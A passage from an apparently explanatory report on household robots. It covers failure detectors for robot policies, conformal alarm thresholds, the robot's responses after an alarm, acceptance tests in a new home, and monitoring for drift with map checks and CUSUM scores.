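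Seligmann and colleagues combine this with a second check, which measures disagreement between plans but needs only one plan per step. The second check divides the disagreement by the robot's speed, since a 1 cm change matters more when the hand is moving slowly and precisely. The combined detector, VLA-FAIL, raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold.

An owner can't install this kind of detector on a robot like NEO, because only the maker can read the network's activations. A tester can ask whether the maker uses one and whether anyone has tested it on the current checkpoint, since retraining the policy can change the activations.

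#### A VLM that judges progress

A VLM can monitor the attempt through video. Agia gave one the task description, the video so far, the time elapsed and the time limit, and asked whether the robot was failing. This method needs no failure examples and no access to the policy, and it can catch a robot that is moving smoothly but doing the wrong thing.

The VLM needs video. When GPT-4o, the VLM in the box-closing test, received only a single image, it classed every successful rollout as a failure. It also took an average of 14 seconds to respond. A cup can fall off a counter in less than one second, so the VLM is better suited to detecting slower failures, such as the robot pushing at a closed drawer for half a minute. If the VLM runs on a server, the check also stops when the internet connection fails.

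#### A predicted outcome

A detector that uses a world model can check the predicted result of a movement before the robot makes it, or compare the prediction with the real camera image afterwards. If the model predicts that the mug will rise with the gripper and the next image shows the mug still on the counter, the grasp has failed.

Judging the prediction before the robot acts could prevent the damage altogether, but it requires a second large model, and Seligmann and colleagues consider comparisons of predicted and real images computationally demanding and noisy. The world model may also share the policy's blind spots or, like 1X's, overestimate the chance of success. Either fault would make the detector miss failures.

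The table compares what the different detectors need.

| Detector | Failure examples | Access inside the policy | Extra computing | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | No | Depends on the design | A small network | Slips and bad grasps in familiar scenes |
| STAC | No | No, but it must request many plans | High | Consistent mistakes |
| ActProbe | Yes | No | About 3 ms | Failures with smooth, steady movements |
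| SAFE | Yes | Yes | Under 1 ms | Kinds of failure absent from its training |
| VLA-FAIL | No | Yes, and to the training data | Small | Smooth failures with ordinary activations |
| VLM on video | No | No | Seconds per answer | Brief or subtle failures |
| Predicted outcome | Depends on the design | No | A world model | Errors that the world model shares |

### Results on simulated and real robots

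Many studies report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. The AUC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so it doesn't measure how often a robot will raise false alarms.

Gu and colleagues tested several detectors on tasks the detectors had been trained on and on new ones. They used three VLAs in simulation and π0-FAST on a real Franka arm. The arm attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts of each. The researchers left three of these tasks out of training at a time to use as new ones.

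| AUC (%) | Simulated, familiar tasks | Simulated, new tasks | Real, familiar tasks | Real, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 81 | 78 | 87 | 64 |
| Similarity to stored activations | 81 | 74 | 80 | 60 |
| LogpZO | 80 | 71 | 64 | 52 |
| Random network distillation | 75 | 66 | 62 | 46 |
| Single-plan version of STAC | 74 | 74 | 45 | 38 |

SAFE was the best of these on real robots, but on new tasks it ranked the failed rollout above the successful one only 64% of the time. The size of that drop would have been hard to predict from the simulated results for new tasks. Gu and colleagues adapted LogpZO and random network distillation to use the VLA's activations, so both might do better in their original form.

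Tests like these have to prevent a detector from scoring well just by measuring elapsed time. The LIBERO simulator ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing one run to the time limit, so a timer alone could separate the two perfectly. Gu and colleagues avoided this by comparing scores at the same moment for every rollout of a task. A buyer who sees a near-perfect score should ask whether the test included a similar safeguard.

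#### How early the warning comes

In one simulated test, SAFE flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first step, when the robot had hardly moved. It may have detected starting positions that the policy handles badly. In some other failed rollouts, people watching saw nothing wrong until time ran out, and the detectors also had trouble catching these failures.

Huang and colleagues compared failure detectors using only the first quarter of each rollout. On new simulated tasks, ActProbe's AUC ranged from 71% to 76% across the four combinations of policy and simulator, compared with 59% to 71% for SAFE. Some of these tasks were household chores in the RoboCasa simulator, such as opening drawers and turning on appliances.

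ActProbe still outperformed the other detectors on a real robot, but its accuracy fell. Huang and colleagues recorded a Unitree G1-D humanoid as it tried to pick up a pear and a milk carton, 12 times each, and ran the detectors on the recordings. ActProbe judged 11 of the 24 trials correctly, which is no better than chance. SAFE got five right and the single-plan version of STAC got one. This was a severe test, because the researchers had trained the detectors and set their thresholds entirely on simulated rollouts of a different robot. Thresholds set in a simulator may therefore be of little use in a real room.

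#### Detectors that watch for different failures

Agia's Sentinel runs STAC and a vision-language model side by side. In the simulated box-closing test, STAC alone caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful rollouts. Sentinel caught all the failures, with a false-alarm rate of 13%. In the tests where robots stalled or drifted, Sentinel raised the detection rate from 44% to 93% and the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

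In the real-world test, a mobile robot pushed a chair into place, with the chair starting in positions outside the training data. The test included ten successful and ten failed rollouts.

| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| GPT-4o on video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 seconds |
| Both (Sentinel) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds |

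Ten out of ten is a good result, although the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The times are measured from the start of the rollout, so they don't show how long the alarm came before any damage. The VLM's time probably excludes the wait for its answer.

Seligmann and colleagues ran a larger real-world test, with six tasks, two VLAs and about 80 rollouts for each policy. They had trained the VLAs further on these tasks, so the results don't cover new ones. They scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are right. VLA-FAIL scored 1.00 on a kitchen task with the policy X-VLA, but 0.63 on a task with cups with π0.5. STAC scored 0.98 on the cups and 0.35 on a task with blocks, both with X-VLA. A detector's score on one chore is therefore weak evidence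 of its score on another, even with the same robot, so each combination of policy and chore needs its own row in the assumption register.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal prediction uses past cases to set an alarm threshold that limits the error rate if new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose a maker has 99 successful rollouts that weren't used to train the detector, and records the detector's highest score in each one. The maker wants false alarms in at most 5% of successful rollouts.

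Now the robot completes another successful rollout. If it resembles the other 99 and no scores tie, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, counting from the lowest. Suppose the threshold is the 95th lowest of the 99 old scores. The new score is above the threshold only if at least 95 old scores are lower, so it must rank from 96 to 100, which has a 5 in 100 chance.

In general, with n successful rollouts and a target of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

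k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For n = 99 and α = 0.05, this gives k = 100 × 0.95 = 95. If a robot attempts ten tasks a day and would complete them all, the target allows an average of one false alarm every two days.

The formula also requires at least 19 successful rollouts for a 5% target. With fewer, k is larger than n, so no old score is high enough to serve as the threshold. Agia set the real STAC threshold with ten rollouts. Even using the highest of ten scores guarantees only that false alarms stay below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

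SAFE uses a threshold that changes during the rollout, because a score that is normal after a minute may indicate failure after five seconds. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold, since some of their tasks vary too much in length. If two detectors each have a 5% false-alarm target and either can raise the alarm, the total false-alarm rate could reach 10%. A maker can lower each target to 2.5%, but then needs at least 39 successful rollouts for calibration.

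#### The bound covers false alarms, not missed failures

The calculation uses only successful rollouts, so it puts no limit on how many failures the detector misses. A detector that gave every rollout a random score would meet the 5% target exactly and miss 95% of failures. A maker that advertises "95% guaranteed" failure detection on this basis is misdescribing the guarantee, which covers only false alarms.

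Bounding missed failures in the same way would require failed rollouts that resemble future failures. These are harder to get, because homes produce new kinds of failure and collecting examples can mean breaking many objects, such as glasses.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a robot does ten tasks a day and fails at one on average. Its detector catches 60% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful tasks. That makes an average of 0.6 correct alarms and 0.45 false ones a day, so about 43% of alarms are false. If the robot improves and fails only once in 100 tasks, about 89% of alarms will be false, even though the detector is no worse.

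### Why moving house breaks the guarantee

The argument about ranks depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. If someone shuffled the 99 old rollouts together with the new one, no statistical test could pick out the new one better than chance. This holds if all 100 are random draws from the same mix of homes, tasks and conditions.

Moving house breaks this condition. Suppose the new kitchen is dimmer than the old one, which raises the detector's scores even when the robot succeeds. If 30% of successful rollouts now exceed the old threshold, the owner gets about three false alarms a day instead of one every two days. A move can also cause missed failures. If a new floor makes failures look smoother to the detector, it may not raise an alarm when the robot drops things, and the owner could wrongly conclude that the robot is reliable.

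New tasks alone can raise a failure detector's false alarm rate above its target. Gu and colleagues calibrated the thresholds of one detector, SAFE, on familiar tasks and used them on new ones. False alarms exceeded the target in three of five sets of tests, one of which used a real robot. Every other detector they tested also exceeded the target in at least one set.

#### How detectors did after a shift

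In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied SAFE under harsher changes, such as clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. They also tried to improve SAFE by rerunning the policy with extra objects in the scene or a reworded instruction, then adding these rollouts to SAFE's training data, calibration data or both.

They report F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of failures caught):

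F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives averages over false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%. The first row is a detector that always predicts failure.

| F1 | Simulated π0 | Simulated OpenVLA | Real π0 | Real π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm every time | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Varied calibration data | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
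| Varied training data | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

On the real robot with π0, an alarm that always sounds has a higher F1 score than every version of the detector. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detectors, because the constant alarm's F1 of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the test rollouts failed, and such an alarm would score far lower with a robot that seldom fails. But the detectors also did poorly at practical settings. With a 10% false-alarm target, SAFE's F1 for real π0 was 0.17, which probably means that it caught about one failure in ten. With varied training data, its F1 was 0.45, which probably means that it caught roughly a third of failures.

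#### Varied calibration data

Rajaprakash and colleagues tested adding varied rollouts as a remedy, and it helped. On the real robot with π0, varied rollouts helped more in the detector's training data than in its calibration data. This makes sense because calibration only moves the threshold, and no threshold can separate successes from failures if they get similar scores, as they might in a dim kitchen.

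Adding more variety doesn't always improve the detector. It generally did worse when the researchers added further changes, such as different lighting and table textures, than when they used only extra objects and reworded instructions. They also say that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee after an arbitrary change. A maker that uses the method should choose variations that are likely to occur in buyers' homes, then test the detector in homes it didn't use during development.

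#### Local recalibration

The owner or the maker can instead collect new successful rollouts in the new home and recompute the threshold. This restores the guarantee as long as later tasks resemble the new rollouts. But if a robot succeeds 56% of the time, as Figure's did in 30 homes, collecting 99 successes takes about 177 supervised attempts.

Collecting 19 successes would take only about 34 attempts, and the threshold would then be the highest of the 19 scores. But a small sample can be unrepresentative by chance, and the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the samples the owner might have collected. With 19 successes, there is a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. With 99, the chance is below 3%.

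Someone also has to confirm that each rollout succeeded. If a cup ends up cracked in the rack and the owner counts the rollout as a success, its high score could raise the threshold and make the detector miss later failures. Recalibration doesn't make the score more informative, so the owner should check separately that the detector still catches failures, using harmless ones such as someone taking a plastic cup out of the gripper.

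#### Adaptive thresholds

A robot can also adjust its alarm threshold as it works. To keep false alarms near 5% of successful tasks, a simple method is to raise the threshold by 0.95 of a small step after each false alarm and lower it by 0.05 of a step after each successful task without an alarm. These changes balance when one successful task in 20 triggers an alarm. If a move to a dim kitchen causes more false alarms, the threshold rises until the rate is back near 5%.

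This doesn't require new tasks to resemble old ones, but it controls only the long-run average, so the first few days after a move may be bad. The robot also needs to find out whether each alarm was false, which is impossible if it always stops and someone else finishes the job. The most serious risk is that the threshold rises so far that the detector misses most failures, which would look like an improvement if only false alarms were counted. A maker should therefore limit how far the threshold can move and have the robot request a check when the threshold reaches that limit.

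### Planners that ask before acting

A language planner can use the same mathematics to decide when to ask a question. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), has the robot ask when several plans remain plausible. Suppose someone says "put the bowl in the microwave" and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one on it. A language model writes a short list of possible actions and gives each a probability.

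To calibrate the system, people record the correct action in many example situations. The score for each example is 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct action. With 99 examples and a 5% target, the threshold q is again the 95th smallest score. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks.

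For example, if q is 0.8, the robot keeps every action whose probability is at least 0.2. If the model gives 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.3 to the metal one, both remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If it gives 0.85 to the plastic bowl and 0.1 to the metal one, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

KnowNo's bound is more useful for safety than a failure detector's. It limits how often the correct action is missing from the robot's list, and so how often the robot goes ahead with a wrong plan. It doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help, so a robot whose weak language model spread its probabilities over many actions would ask about nearly everything.

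Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in simulation and on real robots, including a mobile one in an office kitchen. It reached their target success rates and needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with. The guarantee assumes that the model has a correct description of the objects, that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the action. If the detector misidentifies the metal bowl as plastic, that mistake won't trigger a request for help.

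KnowNo also depends on exchangeability. If none of the example situations come from kosher kitchens, the model might assign 0.95 to the wrong cupboard in a kosher kitchen, and the robot might put a meat plate among the dairy ones without asking. Local examples would help, but providing 99 situations with correct answers is a lot to ask of a family that has just moved in. An owner can start with the requests that would do the most harm if the robot misunderstood them.

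### What the robot should do after an alarm

An alarm is only useful if the robot has a good response to it. The main choices are to stop, try again, ask someone or hand over control, and the best one depends on what has gone wrong and what the robot is holding. Agia argues that erratic movement needs a fast reaction, while a robot that is failing to make progress can wait for a slower check. For example, a robot swinging its arm unpredictably near a shelf of glasses should stop at once, but one that has spent a minute failing to grip a sock can wait for the VLM.

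#### Stopping

Stopping is usually safe for a robot vacuum in the middle of a room, but it can make things worse for a robot with arms or legs. A robot that freezes while tipping a kettle keeps pouring. One that stops with its hand in the oven leaves the door open and the hot shelf exposed, and a two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors falls over.

A safe stop is therefore often a short sequence of actions. With the kettle, the robot has to tip it upright, lower it onto the counter, let go and move its arm away. The whole-body controller has to keep running throughout. The policy shouldn't control this sequence, because the alarm means its movements may be unreliable. A simpler, separately tested routine is better, though it also needs the counter's location.

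Some stages of a task are bad places to stop, such as halfway up a staircase with a full laundry basket. The maker should identify these stages in advance and have the robot check its assumptions before it starts up the stairs. Lowering the alarm threshold at the bottom of the stairs may be worth the extra false alarms, because waiting there does little harm.

#### Trying again

Retrying works well when the failure was bad luck. If each attempt succeeds 70% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts will succeed 91% of the time. But if the robot missed a glass because its camera can't detect the rim, it will probably miss again, and it may knock the glass over. The robot should change something before it retries, for example by moving its head for a better view, and give up after one or two more attempts.

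Even a pause can do harm, as it did for one policy in the LIBERO-Pro2.0 tests, so a maker should test each response with the policy that the robot runs.

#### Asking or handing over

Asking for help works when someone is at home and the question is easy to answer. "Is the white bowl safe in the microwave?" is better than "Task failure detected", because the owner can answer it without knowing anything about the robot. If the robot raises one or two alarms a day and many are false, owners may start to dismiss them without looking. This should be less likely if the robot asks only when the answer would change what it does.

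Handing control to a remote operator takes longer. Owners of 1X's robots book remote sessions for chores, so an employee may not be ready to take over within seconds of an alarm. An operator who has just connected also needs time to work out what is happening, using only the robot's cameras and microphones. The robot should reach a stable position before calling for help, and it needs a fallback for when nobody answers or the connection drops.

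A tester can check how the robot responds to alarms using a plastic cup half full of cold water. If the maker provides a way to trigger an alarm by hand, the tester can trigger one as the robot reaches for the cup, lifts it, carries it across the room and holds it over the rack. The tester should note whether the robot spills the water, blocks the doorway or loses its balance, then repeat the test with the Wi-Fi and mobile connection off. The log should record each alarm, the robot's response and whether the task was really failing, because the robot's owner also needs these records to set a new threshold.

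## Checking the robot on arrival in a home and over the following months

When a robot arrives in a new home, someone has to check which of its assumptions hold there. The order of the checks matters because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, a dropped cup is weak evidence against the policy if the move knocked the camera out of alignment.

| Step | What to do | Assumption it checks |
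|---|---|---|
| 1. Old map | Delete it, or confirm it room by room | The map matches the home |
| 2. Calibration | Have the robot locate and touch a mark at a known position | The camera and joints are where the software places them |
| 3. Survey | Inspect floors, stairs, glass, light and network coverage | The home suits the robot's sensors, wheels and servers |
| 4. Forbidden areas | Make a new map, mark the areas and test the boundaries | The robot's position estimate is accurate enough to keep it out |
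| 5. Supervised tasks | Use plastic cups and cold water, with someone ready to stop the robot | The planner and policy can handle this home's rooms and objects |
| 6. More freedom | Add one chore, room or time of day at a time | Earlier success carries over to the new condition |

### Old maps and calibration

iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuums, tells owners to make a new map for a new home, and some of its models can store ten maps. A factory reset erases the settings on the robot, but customised maps stay in the owner's account, and iRobot's app offers to load them onto the next robot the owner connects. Deleting the map from the robot may therefore not be enough, and the owner should check the account too. If the robot has only been away for repair, it makes sense to keep the map, and the owner can test it by sending the robot to each named room to see whether it goes to the right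 one.

The joints need calibration as well as the camera, because each joint's zero position can be slightly off, as Robot and Chisel's *Robot Calibration for ROS* (2020) explains. Transporting the robot can disturb the joints and the camera's position even if the robot is switched off. Basler's *Camera calibration*, the manual for a stereo camera, recommends recalibration after a strong impact such as a drop.

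Owners of research robots can measure these errors directly. Hello Robot, which makes a wheeled, one-armed robot called Stretch, supplies a program that predicts where the camera should see printed markers on the robot's body and compares this with where it does see them. *URDF Calibration*, Hello Robot's instructions for the newest Stretch, describes how to replace the standard positions in the software's model of the body with measured ones. The user has to enter the full position, not the correction. If a joint is 503 mm from the previous one instead of 500, the user enters 503, because entering 3 would put the joint half a metre from its true place.

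The owner of a consumer robot can tape one cross on the counter 60 cm from the camera and another at 120 cm, then ask the robot to touch each one. If the robot misses the far cross by twice as much as the near one, the camera has probably tilted. If it misses both by the same amount, the camera or the arm may have shifted sideways. This test works only if the robot accepts such a request. Otherwise, the owner may need to ask the maker for a built-in test.

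A session with a remote operator can't replace a test of the robot grasping on its own, because the operator sees when the hand is off target and corrects it. A robot could therefore clear a table under remote control and still miss the cups when working alone. In a thread on Hello Robot's user forum, *Head glitch after turning left found when teleoperating with the web interface*, a Stretch owner learns that the robot needs a new calibration to grasp objects by camera, but that this shouldn't matter for teleoperation.

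### Surveying the home

Makers' set-up instructions are a good source for the survey because they list conditions that have caused trouble. The table combines advice from iRobot with Amazon's *Get Ready to Welcome Astro*. Astro is a wheeled robot without arms that patrols a home and carries small things.

| Feature | Makers' limits and advice | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Floors | Astro crosses height changes of up to 3.5 cm and is incompatible with dark glossy floors and sunken areas | Each threshold, with a ruler |
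| Low objects | Astro can't detect anything lower than 3.5 cm, such as cords, socks and books | What usually lies on the floor by evening |
| Stairs | Astro works on one floor only | Every downward step, including a single one |
| Glass and mirrors | Astro comes with stickers to mark them; iRobot suggests light tape or a small object in front | Anything transparent or shiny that reaches the floor |
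| Light | iRobot asks owners to turn the lights on, even for its laser-mapping models | Each room at the hours when the robot will work |
| Network | Astro needs Wi-Fi to respond to commands | The signal in every corner, with a phone |

The check in the network row is partly for safety. Astro can keep moving without a signal but can't respond to commands, so a spoken "stop" might not work in a dead spot. Amazon recommends marking areas with weak Wi-Fi as out of bounds. The owner should also find out whether the robot has a stop button that works without a network.

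According to iRobot's *Guide to ClearView™ LiDAR Maps*, a laser map can include areas that the sensor detects but the robot can't reach, such as a garden behind a glass door. The owner can't delete these areas, but iRobot recommends splitting them off and labelling them. Otherwise, the robot might drive to the glass door when asked to clean "everywhere".

### Setting forbidden areas

The owner can mark forbidden areas once the map is finished. iRobot warns that its robots may be off by an inch or two, so each area should be slightly larger than the space it protects and cover all of that space, not just the entrance. An error of two inches matters little beside a pet bowl but could be dangerous at the top of the stairs, where a gate is safer because it works even when the map is wrong.

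A boundary that works once may fail under other conditions. If a Roomba enters a forbidden area, iRobot tells the owner to check that the robot started from its dock, that the room is bright enough and that no dust covers the camera. The owner can test the boundary in afternoon light and again in the evening, with tape on the floor marking where it should be.

### Supervised tasks

The first tasks should involve nothing hot, sharp, heavy or breakable. 1X applies a similar rule to NEO, which will arrive with cooking blocked, SMARTmania reports.

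These tasks also test the robot's planner. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a language model controls a simulated robot that works with household devices such as cameras and doorbells. One model, Gemma, succeeded with 66.7% of residents' requests in the main simulated house but only 40.0% in ten additional homes. For tasks involving hazards, its success rate fell from 70.6% to 47.1%. Errors in movement or vision can't explain the drop, because the simulated robot moves without physical errors and gets its object detections from the simulator's data. This is a simulation of one model, but it suggests that a robot with a correct map and good calibration may still make poor decisions in a new home.

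*HomeLoop* also found that the robot intervened wrongly more often than it missed a needed intervention. The supervisor should therefore log what the robot did without reason as well as what it failed to do. For example, if the robot clears away a half-finished jigsaw, the supervisor should log it even if the robot also put every cup in the dishwasher.

### An acceptance test with 20 attempts

Before the robot does a chore alone, it should pass a test with a pass mark that the owner chose in advance. Suppose the robot has to put a cup in the rack in at least 17 of 20 attempts. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly k successes is

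C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. Adding this up for k = 17, 18, 19 and 20 gives the chance of passing.

| True success rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 95% | 98% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 70% | 11% |
| 56% | under 1% |

The test distinguishes fairly well between a robot with a 90% success rate and one with a 70% rate, but a robot with an 80% rate has about an even chance of passing. A robot with a 56% success rate, Figure's average across its 30 test homes, would almost never pass.

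The more chores the owner tests, the more likely a good robot is to fail a test by chance. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time at each of five chores has a 51% chance of failing at least one of the five tests. The owner could allow one repeat of each failed test. That robot would then pass a given chore 98% of the time, but a robot that succeeds only 70% of the time would pass 20% of the time instead of 11%.

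#### What a household can bear

A family can manage 20 attempts at a short chore. In the press trial of NEO, the robot took two minutes to fold one garment under remote control, so 20 garments would take 40 minutes, plus the time to crumple them again. Five such chores would take well over three hours. Few families would do 100 attempts at each, so the stronger evidence from that many attempts has to come from the maker's own trials.

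The owner can limit the damage by ending the test at the fourth failure, when the robot can no longer reach 17 successes. A robot with a 70% success rate would then stop after about 13 attempts on average. If each failure breaks at most one cup, no robot could break more than four. Plastic cups reduce the cost further. If the robot passes with plastic cups, five attempts with cheap glasses would be a sensible next step.

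#### Widening what the robot may do

The owner should change one thing at a time, such as the cup, the counter or the time of day, and record each new range in the assumption register. Someone should stay in the room at first, and later elsewhere in the home, before the robot works in an empty home. If the robot starts failing after a change, the owner can go back one stage and knows which change to investigate.

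The first 100 unsupervised tasks also provide a baseline for the robot's intervention rate, which is the share of tasks in which a person had to step in or redo the work. Five interventions in 100 tasks would suggest a rate of 5%, although the true rate could be between about 2% and 11% (at 95% confidence).

### Drift in inputs, in the body and in what people want

A robot that passed every test in June can fail in December even if its software has not been updated. Three kinds of change can cause this, and each shows up in different data.

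| What changes | Examples | Where it shows | What may look normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Moved furniture, winter light, a new pet | Image brightness, match between map and sensor readings, unfamiliar objects | Marker tests and joint readings |
| The robot's body | Worn gripper pads, loose joints, a dirty lens | Repeated grasps, longer task times, errors in the marker test | The room and the requests |
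| What people want | A new resident, a new diet, a different place for the mugs | People redo or undo the robot's work | All the sensors, and the robot's own record of success |

A reference task helps to tell these apart. Once a month, the owner puts the same cup on the same taped cross under the same lamp and has the robot pick it up ten times. If the robot gets worse at this and its software hasn't changed, the likely cause is its body. If it does as well as before but the daily chores are going badly, the cause is more likely to be the home or the family's wishes.

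Ten attempts are enough to reliably detect only a large decline. A robot that normally succeeds 90% of the time will succeed in six or fewer of the ten only about 1% of the time, so that result is a good reason to investigate. But a robot that has declined to 70% will do that badly only 35% of the time. Recording how long each attempt takes makes the test more sensitive, because a worn gripper may start needing three tries to pick something up before it starts dropping things.

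#### Moved furniture

A robot that relies on a fixed map can lose its position once enough furniture has moved. *A General Framework for Lifelong Localization and Mapping in Changing Environment* (2021) proposes updating the map with these changes while the robot works.

But updating the map can also damage it. iRobot's engineers Narayana, Kolling and colleagues (2020), in *Lifelong update of semantic maps in dynamic environments*, describe how a vacuum keeps its list of rooms correct from one run to the next:

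1. The robot tracks the corners of each room and the lines between rooms as it cleans.
2. After the run, it estimates the walls again and rebuilds the rooms from them.
3. It compares each old room with the new one. Recall is the share of the old room that the new outline covers, and precision is the share of the new outline that lies inside the old room. Both must exceed 50%.
4. If a room fails, the robot makes small corrections on a separate layer of the map. For example, it can close a gap in a wall that it sensed as continuous last time. Large changes stay as sensed.
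5. If the rooms still conflict, the robot rejects the update and keeps the previous map.

Narayana and colleagues tested this on 425 cleaning runs by 25 randomly chosen robots in real homes. Without the corrections, 20.92% of the updates failed. Correcting the walls reduced this to 11.06%, and also correcting the lines between rooms reduced it to 1.41%. These are the company's own figures, and the 50% criterion is lenient, since an update still counts as a success if the new outline covers only 7 m² of a 12 m² nursery.

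Owners should therefore look at the map from time to time. iRobot acknowledges that a robot occasionally updates its map incorrectly, and the company lets owners restore an earlier version. A robot that gets stuck with its wheels still turning may add a long, narrow hallway to the map that doesn't exist. After furniture is moved, owners should start a full mapping run, because a robot sent to clean specific rooms won't search for new space. The laser models keep past maps for only ten days, so owners should save a picture of the map each month.

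Newer research systems try to check the map selectively. In *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (2026), a robot with an arm visited a room four times, and someone moved a large shelf between visits. On its return, the robot first inspected the free space and then the mapped objects near the shelf. Where the new images didn't match the map, it looked more closely and planned a new route. The paper gives no success rate for the experiment, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

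*FOCUS* (2026) sorts each mapped object into one of three states on every visit: still there, replaced or removed. It assumes that nothing moves during a visit, which is true when the residents are out but not when they are in the kitchen at dinner time. It also doesn't link an object that has disappeared to one that has appeared. If someone moves a chair to the window, the system would record a removed chair and a new one, which is enough to avoid the chair but not to carry out a request to "put my chair back".

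#### Light, pets and new residents

Most iRobot vacuums can't navigate in the dark, so one scheduled to clean at five every afternoon may work well all summer and get lost in December. Landmarks can change too. *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (2026) followed a robot outdoors for three months and tested rules for replacing the visual landmarks in its map. In one comparison, the adapted map gave more matches with the current view than the fixed map. Rooms change less than outdoor scenes, but a robot that uses a window as a landmark faces a similar problem when the trees outside lose their leaves.

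A pet or a new resident can cause all three kinds of drift at once. A dog is a moving obstacle, leaves hair in the robot's wheels, and means the robot should no longer put a plate of food on a low table. When a grandparent moves in, "my room" could refer to a different room, and a walking frame may stand where the robot usually turns. The owner should repeat the survey and some supervised tasks, and set the forbidden areas again, even though the home itself is the same.

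#### Wear and dirt

Wear and dirt are easier to fix if the owner recognises their symptoms, which can resemble those of other faults. According to iRobot, dirty rollers can make a vacuum map carpet where there is none. A dusty camera can contribute to the vacuum entering forbidden areas. Either way, the owner may start editing the map when the robot only needs cleaning. The owner should clean the lens and the gripper before trying any other repair, then run the marker test.

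### Detecting a slow rise in interventions

Gradual drift is hard to notice from day to day. If a robot does ten tasks a day, an increase in interventions from 5% to 15% is a change from one every two days to one or two a day, and a single bad day could be due to chance. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence over many tasks.

After each task, the owner or the robot's software updates a score S:

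new S = max(0, old S + w)

The weight w is the natural logarithm of the result's probability at the 15% intervention rate divided by its probability at the 5% rate. For a task with an intervention, w is ln(0.15/0.05), or about +1.10. For a task without one, it is ln(0.85/0.95), or about −0.11. Dividing both weights by 0.11 gives a simple running score that rises by 10 after an intervention, falls by 1 after any other task and never goes below zero.

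Suppose the score starts at zero and the alarm sounds at 30. Each task where the owner steps in adds 10 to the score, and each other task subtracts 1, though the score cannot fall below zero. If the owner steps in on tasks 1, 6, 9 and 14, the score after those tasks is 10, 16, 24 and 30, so the alarm sounds at task 14. The zero limit prevents a long good period from building up credit that would delay a later alarm.

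A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. These averages assume independent tasks and a score that starts at zero:

| Threshold | Tasks between false alarms at 5% | Tasks until the alarm at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 180 | about 24 |
| 30 | about 680 | about 39 |
| 40 | about 2,140 | about 54 |

At ten tasks a day, a threshold of 30 gives a false alarm roughly every ten weeks and detects the rise in about four days. At two tasks a day, detection would take almost three weeks. A maker that monitors thousands of robots would need a much higher threshold, because even one false alarm per robot every seven months would mean dozens a day.

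The false alarm rate depends heavily on the baseline. If the normal rate of interventions is really 8%, a threshold of 30 gives a false alarm about every 160 tasks instead of every 680. The score may also rise if the family starts asking for more laundry, which has always needed more help, even though the robot is no worse at any chore. Separate scores for each chore avoid this but take longer to reach an alarm. Interventions also come in clusters, so a single jammed drawer that stops three tasks in a row would trigger the alarm, which is useful unless somebody already knows about the drawer.

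### When nobody knows whether the task succeeded

CUSUM needs a result for every task, but nobody records whether most household tasks succeeded. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) promotes a feature that lets owners give NEO a list of chores, go out and come back to a cleaner home. Working unattended is the point of such a robot, but if it drops a plate and puts it back chipped, nobody sees the failure happen.

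Owners also stop asking for chores the robot does badly. Suppose a robot does 40 easy tasks a week with 95% success and ten laundry tasks with 40%, or 84% overall. If the family stops asking for laundry, the overall rate rises to 95% even though the robot hasn't improved. The log should therefore count requests for each chore, and someone should ask the family about any chore that disappears from it. Some families stop using the robot altogether, and then there are no failures to log. *Machine Learning and Social Robotics for Detecting Early Signs of Dementia* (2017) cites a study of why people abandoned such technology, in which 70 robots spent about six months in homes.

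Remote operators can hide failures by fixing them. If a robot fails at 10% of its tasks and an operator rescues 80% of those, the owner sees a failure rate of 2%. The owner would see more of the failures if the maker employed fewer operators. As in a home trial, the log should record every rescued task as a failure.

User ratings are also an unreliable check on how well the robot works. In *Help, Anyone?*, Bajones, Weiss and Vincze (2016) had 38 people interact with a robot that a hidden person controlled and made to malfunction. Malfunctions that participants could fix themselves didn't seem to lower their ratings of the robot's intelligence or likability. This is encouraging for robots that ask for help, but an owner who rates the robot highly may still have to fix problems every day.

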